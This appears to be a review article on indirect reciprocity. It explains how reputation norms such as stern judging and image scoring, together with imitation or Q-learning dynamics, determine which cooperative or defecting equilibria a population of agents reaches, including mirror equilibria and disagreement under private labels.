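# Multiple equilibria in coordinated learning of social norms for assigning reputations

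## The game, the reputation labels and the rules for judging

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation, in which an agent helps one stranger and later gets help from a different one. Suppose two strangers trade once on an online marketplace and will never deal with each other again. The seller can send the goods or send junk, and the buyer can pay or cancel the payment. Each can see only the other's mark, a thumbs up or thumbs down that earlier partners left. Within this single trade, each gains by cheating. That may change if future partners look at the mark, but it depends on how they react to a thumbs down and on what people mean when they give one. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether a seller who refuses to ship to a known cheat deserves a good mark or a bad one, and the marks mean little if traders are evenly split on this.

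Biologists, economists and computer scientists study such situations with small models in which agents play a simple game, carry labels and learn from experience. The population can settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, and in some patterns nobody cooperates.

### The donation game and its labels

Most of these models use the donation game, in which one agent can give another a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b > c > 0. Giving counts as cooperation and declining to give as defection. In *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016), only one agent of the pair decides, and b = 5 and c = 1, a ratio that several later studies kept. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (Xu, García and Handfield, 2019), both agents decide at once, which amounts to two donations in opposite directions.

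| Own action | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | b = 5 |
| Cooperate | −c = −1 | b − c = 4 |

Defecting earns an agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so a self-interested agent that plays once will defect. Two such agents earn 0 each when they could have earned 4 each by cooperating, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the same two agents met repeatedly, each could respond directly to how the other had treated it, but strangers need another way to sustain cooperation.

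Each agent has a label, Good (1) or Bad (0), which a partner can see before acting. Santos and colleagues stress that the labels start out with no meaning, and being Good has no advantage in the model until agents begin to treat Good partners better.

An action rule specifies whether a player cooperates or defects, given the partner's label. With two labels and two actions, there are four such rules. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors ignore the label. Discriminators cooperate with Good partners and defect on Bad ones. The fourth rule is to cooperate with Bad partners and defect on Good ones. Santos and colleagues call this "paradoxical" discrimination, though it is paradoxical only if one takes the words Good and Bad literally.

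In some models, an agent's action can also depend on its own label. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) define action rules this way in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. The combinations of the agent's label and its partner's give four situations, and so sixteen possible rules, which they write as four-digit binary numbers. The discriminator is 0101, or rule 5, and its reverse is 1010, or rule 10.

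### Norms as four bits

After an encounter, a rule called the norm gives the agent that acted a new label, based on what it did and the label of its partner. There are four possible cases, listed here in a fixed order: defecting on a Bad partner, defecting on a Good one, cooperating with a Bad one and cooperating with a Good one. With 1 for Good and 0 for Bad, each norm can be written as a string of four bits, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible norms. Five of them come up repeatedly.

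| Norm | Defect on Bad | Defect on Good | Cooperate with Bad | Cooperate with Good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| Image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1001 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1011 |

Always Bad is useless because partners can't learn anything from a label that never changes. The other four norms all assign Good for cooperating with a Good partner and Bad for defecting against one. They differ on conduct towards Bad partners, and together they cover all four ways of filling in those two columns. In the earlier example, the seller who refuses to ship to a known cheat is labelled Bad under image scoring and shunning, but Good under stern judging and simple standing. If the seller ships anyway, the label is Good under image scoring and simple standing, but Bad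 under shunning and stern judging.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the norm for its mixture of prompt forgiveness and implacable punishment. Under stern judging, every encounter offers one move that earns Good and one that earns Bad, so a single act is enough to restore or ruin a reputation. Shunning does not always offer both moves, because an agent that meets a Bad partner is judged Bad whatever it does.

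Researchers sort norms by how much information they use. A first-order norm depends only on the action, and image scoring is the standard example. A second-order norm also uses the partner's label, as do the other norms in the table except always Bad. A third-order norm adds the acting agent's previous label, which doubles the number of cases to eight and raises the number of possible norms to 256.

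Models also allow for mistakes. In the main runs of Santos and colleagues, an agent that means to cooperate fails to do so 8 percent of the time, and an observer assigns the wrong label 1 percent of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues flip about one new label in a thousand. Mistakes are included partly for realism and partly because occasional flips make the share of Good agents settle at a long-run value that does not depend on the initial labels.

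Papers number the norms differently, so names are safer. Anastassacos and colleagues read the four bits in the order of the table and convert them to a decimal number, which makes image scoring norm 3 and shunning norm 1. Xu and colleagues start with cooperation towards a Good partner and end with defection on a Bad one, which makes image scoring norm 10 and shunning norm 8. Stern judging is 9 and simple standing 11 in both papers, because the two orders differ only in swapping the outermost bits, and both of those bits are 1 for these norms. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) numbers image scoring 4 and stern judging 7, while *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* uses letters, with GBBG for stern judging. The word "norm" also varies in meaning. It refers to the judging rule alone here, but *Exact conditions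 for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* uses "social norm" for the action rule and the judging rule together.

### Equilibrium, invasion and the stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. When the donation game is played once and without labels, its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

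Being an equilibrium is a fairly weak property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players get 2 each if both choose S1 and 1 each otherwise. A population in which everybody plays S2 is in equilibrium, because an agent that switches to S1 alone still gets 1. But since switching doesn't lower an agent's payoff, S1 players can multiply by chance, and as soon as two of them meet, they get 2 each and do better than the rest.

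Biologists therefore also require that a population can resist invasion by a few agents using a different strategy. Write π(x | y) for what strategy x earns against strategy y. Strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival μ, either π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or those two payoffs are equal and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ). In words, the rival earns less than the residents do against residents, or it earns the same against residents but less than they do against other rivals of its kind.

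That definition suits very large populations. In a small one, even a poor strategy sometimes spreads by luck. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the probability that one newcomer's strategy eventually replaces everyone else's. If the newcomer earns the same as the residents, that probability is 1/Z in a population of Z agents, or 2 percent when Z is 50. The newcomer can invade if its probability is above 1/Z, and the residents repel it if the probability is below 1/Z. At exactly 1/Z, any takeover is neutral drift, the spread by chance of a variant that is neither better nor worse.

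When theorists say that a norm makes cooperation stable, they usually mean that a population with one action rule and one norm can resist invasion by any other *action rule* while the norm stays fixed. Such a population can still be invaded by an agent that acts like everyone else but judges differently.

The stag hunt is a simple example of a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A share of a stag is worth 4, but catching a stag takes both hunters, so one who tries alone gets 0. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, and both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium.

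Two hunters may both prefer the stag equilibrium and still not reach it. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the odds are even will hunt hare. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stag hunt in which joint cooperation gives each player 4, cooperating alone 0, defecting on a cooperator 2 and joint defection 1. In that game cooperation is better when p exceeds one third, so a hunter who thinks the odds are even should go for the stag. Game theorists call an equilibrium "risk-dominant" if its action earns more on average at even odds.

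Skyrms also shows how repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each in total, while a defector facing one of them expects 7. Two defectors expect 5 each, while a conditional cooperator facing a defector expects 4. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, so cooperating is now a matter of trust, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Anastassacos and colleagues see reputation as having a similar effect among strangers.

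### Copying others and learning from one's own rewards

When a game has several equilibria, the one a population reaches depends on where it starts and how its members learn. Two kinds of learning recur in this literature.

In imitation dynamics, agents copy others who earn more. The usual procedure picks two agents at random, a learner and a role model, and compares their average payoffs. The learner adopts the model's strategy with probability

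P = 1 / (1 + e^(−wΔ)),

where Δ is the model's payoff minus the learner's and w measures how strongly payoffs count. With w = 1, a learner copies a model who earns 1 more with probability 0.73, a model who earns the same with probability 0.5, and a model who earns 1 less with probability 0.27. At w = 0 copying is a coin toss. As w grows very large, learners copy every better earner and never a worse one. Now and then an agent tries a strategy at random, which is how new strategies enter.

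To make the calculation tractable, Santos et al. and Xu et al. assume that such experiments are rare, so that at most two strategies are present at any time. They also assume that labels settle before anyone changes strategy.

Q-learning needs no role model. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe a method, from Watkins's work of 1989, in which an agent steadily improves its estimates of how good each action is in each situation. The estimate Q(s, a) stands for the long-run reward of taking action a in situation s. In the simplest reputation models the situation is just the partner's label, so an agent keeps four numbers: the value of cooperating and of defecting, with a Good partner and with a Bad one. After each encounter it changes one of them:

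Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent there. The learning rate β sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Anastassacos and colleagues use β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

Suppose an agent values cooperating with a Good partner at 10 and defecting on one at 12. It cooperates, the partner does too, and the reward is 4. The next partner is Bad, and the agent's best estimate for that situation is 8. The bracket comes to 4 + 0.99 × 8 − 10 = 1.92, and the estimate rises only from 10 to 10.0192. The agent still rates defecting higher, so it will usually defect on the next Good partner it meets. To explore, these learners pick an action at random in one encounter in ten, so with two actions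 to choose from they take the lower-rated one about 5 percent of the time.

Reputation gives agents a reason to cooperate only if they value future rewards, and the discount factor γ sets how much they do. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 now, while any benefit from a Good label comes only in later encounters, when other agents see it. With γ = 0, an agent would consider only the current trade and would learn to defect. With γ = 0.99, a steady income of 4 per round is worth 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400, so a loss of 1 today can be small compared with a change in that income.

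An imitator needs to know how others behave and how well they do, and it copies a complete strategy in one step, whereas a Q-learner sees only its own rewards and builds a strategy one estimate at a time. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) contrasts following one's peers with introspective learning. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge on the right values if the environment's rules are fixed, but in a population of learners the environment consists of other agents who are also changing their behaviour.

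Opinions differ on how much the choice between imitation and Q-learning matters. Xu and colleagues, who model imitation, cite the view that in the long run it behaves much like reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning. By contrast, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) argues that experiments often contradict the assumption that people copy successful neighbours, and that copying leaves out the pursuit of long-term payoff. Anastassacos and colleagues use Q-learning themselves but credit imitation models with successfully predicting human behaviour. Running both kinds of learner on the same game under the same norm would show how much the choice matters for reputations.

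### What agents have to agree on

Anastassacos and colleagues point out that agents in a reputation system face two coordination problems. The agents must agree on how the labels should affect their actions and on the norm for assigning the labels.

The trouble over meaning arises because the labels are arbitrary. Labels can guide cooperation if everybody is a discriminator, who cooperates with partners marked 1 and defects on those marked 0. They can guide it just as well if everybody does the reverse, provided that the norm fits. This is called a mirror equilibrium, the same behaviour with the two labels swapped. A mixture of the two strategies fails. In a population where everybody carries a 1, discriminators cooperate with everybody and their opposites cooperate with nobody, although each group's rule might work well if everybody followed it.

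Norms also have mirror images. Swapping the reputation labels turns image scoring (0011) into 1100, under which defectors earn a 1 and cooperators a 0. Four of the sixteen norms, including stern judging, stay the same when the labels are swapped. The other twelve form six mirror pairs, so Santos and colleagues count only ten distinct norms.

Judges may also follow different norms. If one follows stern judging and another follows image scoring, the seller who turned away the cheat gets a Good label from the first and a Bad label from the second. The label then depends on which judge was watching as well as on what the seller did, and later partners cannot separate the two influences.

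Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming an imposed norm, which a central judge or a population of like-minded observers applies to everybody. Agents then choose only their actions. Xu and colleagues call this arrangement "top-down" and contrast it with a "bottom-up" one, in which each agent judges by its own norm. The term "bottom-up" also appears in the title of *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation* (2025). In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) lists central assignment among the usual assumptions that researchers should relax.

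Without an imposed norm, a model has to specify who judges. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the judge is the partner in the encounter, and in the decentralised version that Anastassacos and colleagues study, it is a third agent drawn at random. The resulting label is public in both models, so all agents see the same one. If labels are private, each observer holds its own opinion, and observers can disagree even when they share a norm. Judging has no direct effect on the judge's payoff in either model. An agent's strategy now consists of an action rule and a norm. Xu and colleagues combine 4 action rules with 16 norms, which gives 64 possible strategies, while Anastassacos and colleagues combine 16 action rules with 16 norms, which gives 256.

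## Fixed norms, 1998 to 2016: which rules sustain cooperation and why defection stays stable

Early models of indirect reciprocity imposed one norm and made every label public, to find out which action rules would survive. Economists worked on versions of this problem before biologists did. *Stern-Judging* credits Sugden with a norm called standing and Kandori with one that closely resembles stern judging. But most later work started from a simpler norm, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998).

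### Image scoring and its critics

Nowak and Sigmund's agents help partners who have helped others in the past. Cooperation can be stable in their model only if the probability q of knowing a partner's image exceeds c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit of being helped. An agent gives up c to earn a good image and receives b in return only if the next potential helper knows that image, so helping is worthwhile when qb > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, potential helpers must know the image in more than one encounter in five.

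Image scoring penalises agents for refusing to help cheats. A discriminator that meets a Bad partner defects, as it should, and becomes Bad itself. The next discriminator to meet it defects and becomes Bad too, so a single mistaken label can spread through a population in which nobody meant to cheat. Xu and colleagues summarise this flaw as a failure to distinguish justified punishment from ordinary uncooperative behaviour.

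Leimar and Hammerstein raised doubts of this kind in 2001. In 2003, Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once agents make errors, but standing can. Standing requires more information, because an observer has to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* still cites these two papers as the main reason for doubting image scoring. A small calculation shows why errors matter so much and what image scoring has in common with better norms.

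### One tipping point for four norms

In a very large population, a share x of the agents are discriminators and the rest are unconditional defectors. Agents meet at random, and each one decides whether to give as often as it is the potential recipient. Each time an agent decides, it gets a new public label, which is wrong with probability e. Agents always carry out the action they intend, and the distribution of labels settles before any agent changes its action rule. The share of the whole population with a Good label is h.

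Discriminators and defectors behave differently only when the partner is Good, which happens with probability h. The discriminator then cooperates and the defector defects. Image scoring, shunning, stern judging and simple standing all assign Good to the first act and Bad to the second. Allowing for errors, the discriminator comes away Good with probability 1 − e and the defector with probability e. When the partner is Bad, both defect, so both get the same label, whatever the norm says about that case. Overall, then, a discriminator is more likely than a defector to be Good, by

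h(1 − e) − he = h(1 − 2e).

A Good label brings in b whenever the next donor is a discriminator, so on average it is worth bx. The discriminator also has a cost that the defector avoids, since it pays c whenever its partner is Good. Its net advantage is

bx · h(1 − 2e) − ch = h [ bx(1 − 2e) − c ].

Because h is positive, only the bracket decides which rule pays better. Discriminating beats defecting when x is above

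x* = c / (b(1 − 2e)),

which is the tipping point. With b/c = 5 it is 20 percent if there are no errors and 20.4 percent if one label in a hundred is wrong. With b/c = 10 it falls to about 10 percent. Apart from the errors, this is Nowak and Sigmund's condition again, with the share of agents who act on the label in place of the probability of knowing it. The figure of 20 percent comes up again when experimenters place fixed discriminators among Q-learners.

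The derivation does not depend on how a norm treats conduct towards Bad partners, so the tipping point is the same under all four norms. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) found that under all four, an infinite population of imitators with public labels generally ended up in one of two stable states, either all defectors or all discriminators.

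Mistakes in acting raise the threshold somewhat. If an agent that means to cooperate fails with probability ε, the threshold becomes c / (b(1 − ε)(1 − 2e)). It is about 22 percent at the error rates in the main runs of Santos and colleagues, which are 8 percent for actions and 1 percent for labels. Setting x = 1 shows that an established population of discriminators keeps defectors out if b/c > 1/((1 − ε)(1 − 2e)). Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase derive the same condition for stern judging in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, with one more factor for defections that observers mistake for cooperation.

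Sharing a threshold does not make the four norms equally good at getting a population past it. The factor h in front of the bracket sets how strongly learning pushes, and it varies a great deal. Solving for the level at which labels settle gives

h = (1 − e) / (1 + (1 − x)(1 − 2e)) under stern judging and simple standing,

h = e / (1 − x(1 − 2e)) under image scoring and shunning.

If half the population discriminates, with b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.01, about 66 percent of agents are Good under the first pair of norms and about 2 percent under the second. Discriminators then out-earn defectors by 0.96 under the first pair and by only 0.03 under the second. In the imitation formula with w = 1, a defector that compares itself with an average discriminator switches with probability 0.72 under stern judging and 0.51 under image scoring.

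### What separates the four norms

Now suppose that everybody discriminates. Under stern judging and simple standing, a discriminator does the approved thing with every partner, so it is Good unless an observer makes a mistake, and h = 1 − e. Under image scoring and shunning, a discriminator that meets a Bad partner becomes Bad. The balance of labels is then

h = h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e,

and the solution is h = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. Rarer errors only make the decline slower. Since discriminators cooperate only with Good partners, half of all encounters end in defection even though nobody in the population is a defector.

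Failed attempts to cooperate make this much worse. With Santos and colleagues' two error rates, the same calculation gives about 10 percent of discriminators a Good reputation under image scoring and shunning, compared with 92 percent under stern judging and simple standing.

The norms also differ in whether they keep out unconditional cooperators. Such agents do no direct harm, but defectors can easily invade a population full of them. When a few cooperators appear among discriminators, the two types behave differently only towards Bad partners, who make up a share 1 − h of the population. The cooperator helps these partners, which reduces its payoff by c, and the discriminator does not. Depending on the norm, the extra help may be rewarded or punished.

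| Norm | Share Good among discriminators | Cooperator's payoff minus discriminator's | With b = 5, c = 1, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1/2 | (1 − h)[b(1 − 2e) − c] | +1.95 |
| Shunning | 1/2 | −(1 − h)c | −0.50 |
| Simple standing | 1 − e | −(1 − h)c | −0.01 |
| Stern judging | 1 − e | −(1 − h)[b(1 − 2e) + c] | −0.06 |

Cooperators can invade only under image scoring. If there were no errors and everyone started out Good, 1 − h would be zero and cooperators would earn the same as discriminators. Errors give cooperators a clear advantage, which is why Panchanathan and Boyd's conclusion depends on errors.

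Under image scoring, cooperation erodes slowly. With all three rules present, cooperators out-earn discriminators by (1 − h)[bx(1 − 2e) − c], and discriminators out-earn defectors by h[bx(1 − 2e) − c]. The bracketed term is positive when x, the share of discriminators, is above the tipping point x*. Cooperators then earn the most, and their growth reduces x. When x reaches x*, all three rules earn the same and only chance moves the population. Once chance takes x below x*, both advantages reverse and defectors take over.

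Shunning has a different defect. Discriminators are stable under it, but they spend half their encounters refusing to help one another.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues found a way for both norms to sustain cooperation. In their model, a panel of observers broadcasts a single public label for each agent. A tolerant panel announces Good if at least one member thinks the agent is Good. A panel of two is typically enough. If one observer sees a discriminator refuse a Bad partner, the discriminator can still keep its Good label if the other saw it cooperate. With such a panel, shunning can support as much cooperation as stern judging. Shunning's poor record in other models is therefore partly due to the assumption that a single observer's latest judgement settles the label.

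### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in papers of 2004 and 2006, searched a whole space of norms rather than studying only those that researchers had thought of individually, such as image scoring and standing. They paired each of the 256 third-order norms, which take account of the actor's previous label, with each of the 16 action rules that depend on both agents' labels. That makes 4,096 combinations, the number given in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021). Swapping the labels leaves 64 combinations unchanged and turns each of the others into a different combination that works identically, so only 2,080 are distinct. Santos, Pacheco and Santos use this smaller figure in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*.

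Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations of a norm and an action rule in which nearly everybody cooperates and no other action rule can invade. They found eight, now known as the leading eight. Their norms assign the same reputation in five of the eight cases.

| Acting agent | Partner | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | either | Good |
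| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | either | either |

The three cells marked "either" can be filled in 2³ = 8 ways. The fixed cells correspond to the four principles that Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase list. Good agents cooperate with each other and stay Good. Anyone who defects against a Good partner becomes Bad. A Good agent can refuse to cooperate with a Bad one and stay Good. A Bad agent can become Good again by cooperating with a Good one. People's judgements mostly fit these principles, though the evidence is mixed on whether they see refusing to cooperate with a Bad agent as justified.

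Two of the eight norms are simple, meaning that they ignore the actor's own label. For these norms, the second and fourth rows of the table must be identical, so defecting on a Bad partner always earns Good. The only remaining choice is the label for cooperating with a Bad partner, which is Good under simple standing and Bad under stern judging. Image scoring and shunning are excluded because both label a Good agent Bad for refusing a Bad partner.

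*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains these results by calculating the long-run value of a Good label. Among discriminators, this value is exactly b under any norm that ignores the actor's own label. The label lasts until the agent next decides whether to give, and the agent receives one extra benefit on average before then. The agent's next label does not depend on the old one. An action rule is stable if the improvement in the label multiplied by its value exceeds c in every situation where the rule prescribes cooperation, and is less than c in every situation where it prescribes defection.

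For discriminators under image scoring, the test requires b(1 − 2e) > c when the partner is Good and b(1 − 2e) < c when the partner is Bad. These conditions cannot both hold, because helping either partner improves the donor's reputation by the same amount under image scoring, so a Good label valuable enough to justify helping a Good partner also justifies helping a Bad one.

The same test recovers the leading eight, which are stable for any b > c when errors are very rare. It also finds sixteen norms that need b > 2c. Under these, a Bad agent regains its Good label by defecting on a Good partner. The agent therefore misses one benefit while Bad but also avoids one donation, so avoiding the label is worth only b − c, which must exceed c for cooperation to be worthwhile.

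All of these tests hold the norm fixed, and the leading eight lose much of their protection once a population can drift from one norm to another.

### Why defection stays stable

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these norms. If everybody defects, an agent that cooperates loses c and gains nothing from its label, because no one acts on labels. Defecting is therefore the best reply. This argument doesn't depend on the norm, so it applies to every norm, second-order or third-order. In the terms of Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, a Good label has zero value among defectors. The tipping-point formula gives the same result, since a lone discriminator at x = 0 earns hc less than the defectors around it.

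A good norm changes the type of game. Suppose agents choose between discriminating and defecting under stern judging, with b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.01. An agent's average payoff then depends on what everyone else does.

| Own rule | Everyone else defects | Everyone else discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 0.10 |
| Discriminate | −0.50 | 3.96 |

In the bare donation game, defecting was better by 1 in both columns. Here it is better only in the first, where everyone else defects, so the game is a stag hunt in which discriminating corresponds to hunting stag. A lone discriminator among defectors loses 0.50 because it donates to those who are Good. Under stern judging, half of them are, since a defector becomes Good by defecting on a Bad partner and Bad by defecting on a Good one. A lone defector among discriminators gains 0.10 because it is occasionally labeled Good and receives a donation.

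At b/c = 5, this stag hunt is less risky than Skyrms's example, in which a hunter should go for stag only if the chance that the other does so is above three quarters. Here discriminating pays better than defecting once about a fifth of the population discriminates. When discriminators and defectors are equally common, discriminating pays better if b/c is above 2/(1 − 2e), or about 2.04. An agent with no idea what the others will do should therefore discriminate at b/c = 5 but defect at b/c = 1.5, where the tipping point is 68 percent. Cooperation is an equilibrium at both ratios, but a population that starts from random behaviour is much less likely to reach it at the lower one.

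*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to groups. In its main case, three players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally. Universal defection is again stable under every norm. Cooperation is most robust under 128 combinations of norm and action rule that follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". For groups of two, this principle reduces to the leading eight.

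For a given norm and action rule, the long-run share of Good labels can depend on its starting level in group games, but not in pairwise ones. Even if nearly everybody in a pairwise game is Bad, a few mistaken Good labels give others someone to cooperate with, and so a way to restore their own standing. For groups, Wei and colleagues found two long-run levels in 12 of the 128 combinations. If too few agents are Good at the outset, almost everybody ends up Bad and cooperation stops, although every agent still follows the cooperative action rule. A Bad agent in a group of three rarely finds two Good partners at once, so it has few chances to recover.

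### The same cooperation with the labels swapped

Cooperative equilibria come in pairs. If we swap the reputations 0 and 1 throughout a population at equilibrium, and rewrite the action rule and the norm to match, everyone acts as before and earns the same, so the new population is also at equilibrium.

When the labels 0 and 1 are swapped, an agent whose action rule was to cooperate with partners marked 1 now cooperates with those marked 0. The norm changes in two steps. First, the two bits for defecting swap positions, as do the two for cooperating, because partners' labels have swapped. Then every bit flips, because the labels that the norm assigns have swapped too.

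For simple standing, 1011 becomes 0111 and then 1000. Under this norm, a 1 now means a bad reputation, and only refusing to help a partner marked 0 earns it. For stern judging, 1001 becomes 0110 and then 1001 again, so the norm is its own mirror image.

For most norms, the mirror equilibrium exists only under a different norm, so imposing the norm also determines what the labels mean. For example, a population of reversed discriminators, who help partners marked 0 and refuse those marked 1, is unstable under simple standing. Half of them end up marked 0 and half marked 1, and each gains 2.5 from being helped and loses 0.5 by helping. A defector among them is also equally likely to get either label, so it gains the same 2.5 and loses nothing.

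Under stern judging, both discriminators and reversed discriminators sustain cooperation. Reversed discriminators help partners marked 0 and refuse partners marked 1, and stern judging assigns a 0 for either action. In a population of reversed discriminators, everyone is therefore marked 0 and everyone cooperates. Defection is also an equilibrium, so stern judging, the norm that gives the most cooperation, has three stable outcomes.

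If a population consists of ordinary and reversed discriminators and there are no errors, stern judging assigns a 1 to every act by an ordinary discriminator and a 0 to every act by a reversed one. Each group therefore helps only its own members. If y is the share of ordinary discriminators, b = 5 and c = 1, ordinary discriminators earn 4y each and reversed ones earn 4(1 − y). At an even split everybody earns 2, half of what they would earn if all followed the same convention. The larger group earns more and attracts imitators, so the tipping point between the two conventions is one half. Neither convention is inherently favoured, since they differ only in the names of the labels.

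### Which equilibrium small populations reach

Predicting how much time a population will spend in each equilibrium takes more than a list of the equilibria. In large populations, the time depends largely on the starting point. In small ones, chance can move the population past a tipping point, and some equilibria are much easier to leave than others.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub simulated competition among 64 tribes of 64 agents, each tribe with its own third-order norm. Within a tribe, agents copied the action rules of higher earners. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and in most versions of the model the richer tribe tended to win. The loser's norm then shifted, bit by bit, towards the winner's. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b and began recording norms after 9,000 generations of each run.

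The norm that emerged was stern judging, which ignores the actor's own label, although agents could use it. Changing how the conflicts worked affected how quickly the norm emerged but not which norm it was. The paper acknowledges that passing on a norm one bit at a time is artificial. It also assumes that everybody in a tribe shares the same norm, and notes that agents would otherwise have no reason to trust a label assigned by somebody else.

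Santos and colleagues returned to the question in 2016 with a single population and all sixteen simple norms. For each norm, they calculated how often chance and imitation would replace one action rule with another, and used this to find the share of time the population spends under each rule. They then averaged the amount of cooperation under each rule, weighted by that share, to get a "cooperation index", the long-run fraction of encounters that end in a donation.

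Stern judging had the highest index at every population size Xu and colleagues tried, from 5 agents to 130. Simple standing came second and caught up as populations grew. Image scoring and shunning had low but positive values, and most of the other norms stayed close to zero. Xu and colleagues say that only two of the sixteen norms enable cooperation, which is fair if "enable" means sustaining it at a high level.

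The payoff calculations help explain the ranking. In a population of 50, a tipping point of 22 percent is about 11 agents. Discriminators can displace defectors if chance raises their number from one to about 11, because imitation then spreads their strategy. Under stern judging, defectors must reach about 39 by chance to displace discriminators, and they face a much larger disadvantage along the way. The population therefore leaves defection far more readily than it returns to it. Under stern judging it spends roughly half its time with everybody discriminating and half with everybody discriminating in reverse, and most agents cooperate in both states. Santos and colleagues call stern judging the only norm that succeeds whichever way round the labels are used.

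Simple standing does worse than stern judging in small populations because unconditional cooperators can take over by drift, and defectors then replace them easily. With the study's error rates, unconditional cooperators earn only about 0.08 less than discriminators under simple standing, so their spread is close to neutral. Under stern judging they earn about 0.42 less, because helping a Bad partner also loses them their Good label. Drift is weaker in larger populations, where even a small disadvantage stops cooperators from spreading, so simple standing catches up with stern judging.

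Under simple standing, more mistakes in acting or labelling surprisingly raise cooperation, because they create Bad agents, and discriminators keep more of their payoff only when there are Bad agents to refuse. Under shunning, mistakes in acting lower cooperation, but mistakes in labelling raise it, because some agents that would otherwise stay Bad are labelled Good. Stern judging stayed ahead of the other norms at every error rate tested.

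Stability alone does not show that a norm sustains cooperation. In the 2016 model, no rival has an advantage among discriminators under either shunning or stern judging, but under shunning the discriminators mostly carry Bad labels and mostly defect. Under image scoring, no action rule is secure against rivals in this sense, and the population spends most of its time in universal defection.

The two leading norms, stern judging and simple standing, can also sustain cooperation when sharing information about behaviour lowers an agent's payoff. In the 2018 paper on costly reputation building by Santos and colleagues, the recipient decides whether to report what the donor did, and loses some payoff by reporting. Each agent would rather leave reporting to others, but if nobody reports, labels carry no information and cooperation collapses. The model therefore lets donors anticipate whether a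 recipient will report. Donors can then favour recipients who report, who thereby recover the payoff they lost. Cooperation survived only under these two norms, and only when reporting lowered payoffs slightly and donors' guesses were accurate.

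## Private opinions, 2010 to 2026: disagreement under a shared norm

In the models so far, every label is public. When labels are private, agents that follow the same norm can still disagree about one another, because each observer keeps its own list of who is Good and who is Bad. Under most norms, an observer judges an agent by both the agent's action and the partner's label on that list.

Observers may start to disagree when one of them misreads a single act or misses an encounter that others saw. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) point out in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that these small differences grow, because observers who disagree about an agent also interpret its later encounters differently.

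### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora all follow stern judging, all discriminate and all consider one another Good.

1. Ben helps Ana. Carl mistakes this for a refusal and marks Ben Bad, while the others mark Ben Good.
2. Dora helps Ben. Ana sees help for a Good agent and marks Dora Good. Carl sees help for a Bad agent and marks Dora Bad.
3. Carl meets Ben and refuses to help. Carl thinks this is justified, but the others see a refusal to help a Good agent and mark Carl Bad.
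4. Ana helps Dora. Ben marks Ana Good, and Carl marks Ana Bad.

After four encounters, Carl considers the other three Bad and they consider him Bad, even though he made only one mistake and nobody broke the norm. Refusing in the second step would not have helped Dora, because Ana would then have marked her Bad and Carl would have marked her Good. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki trace a similar case with three agents in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*.

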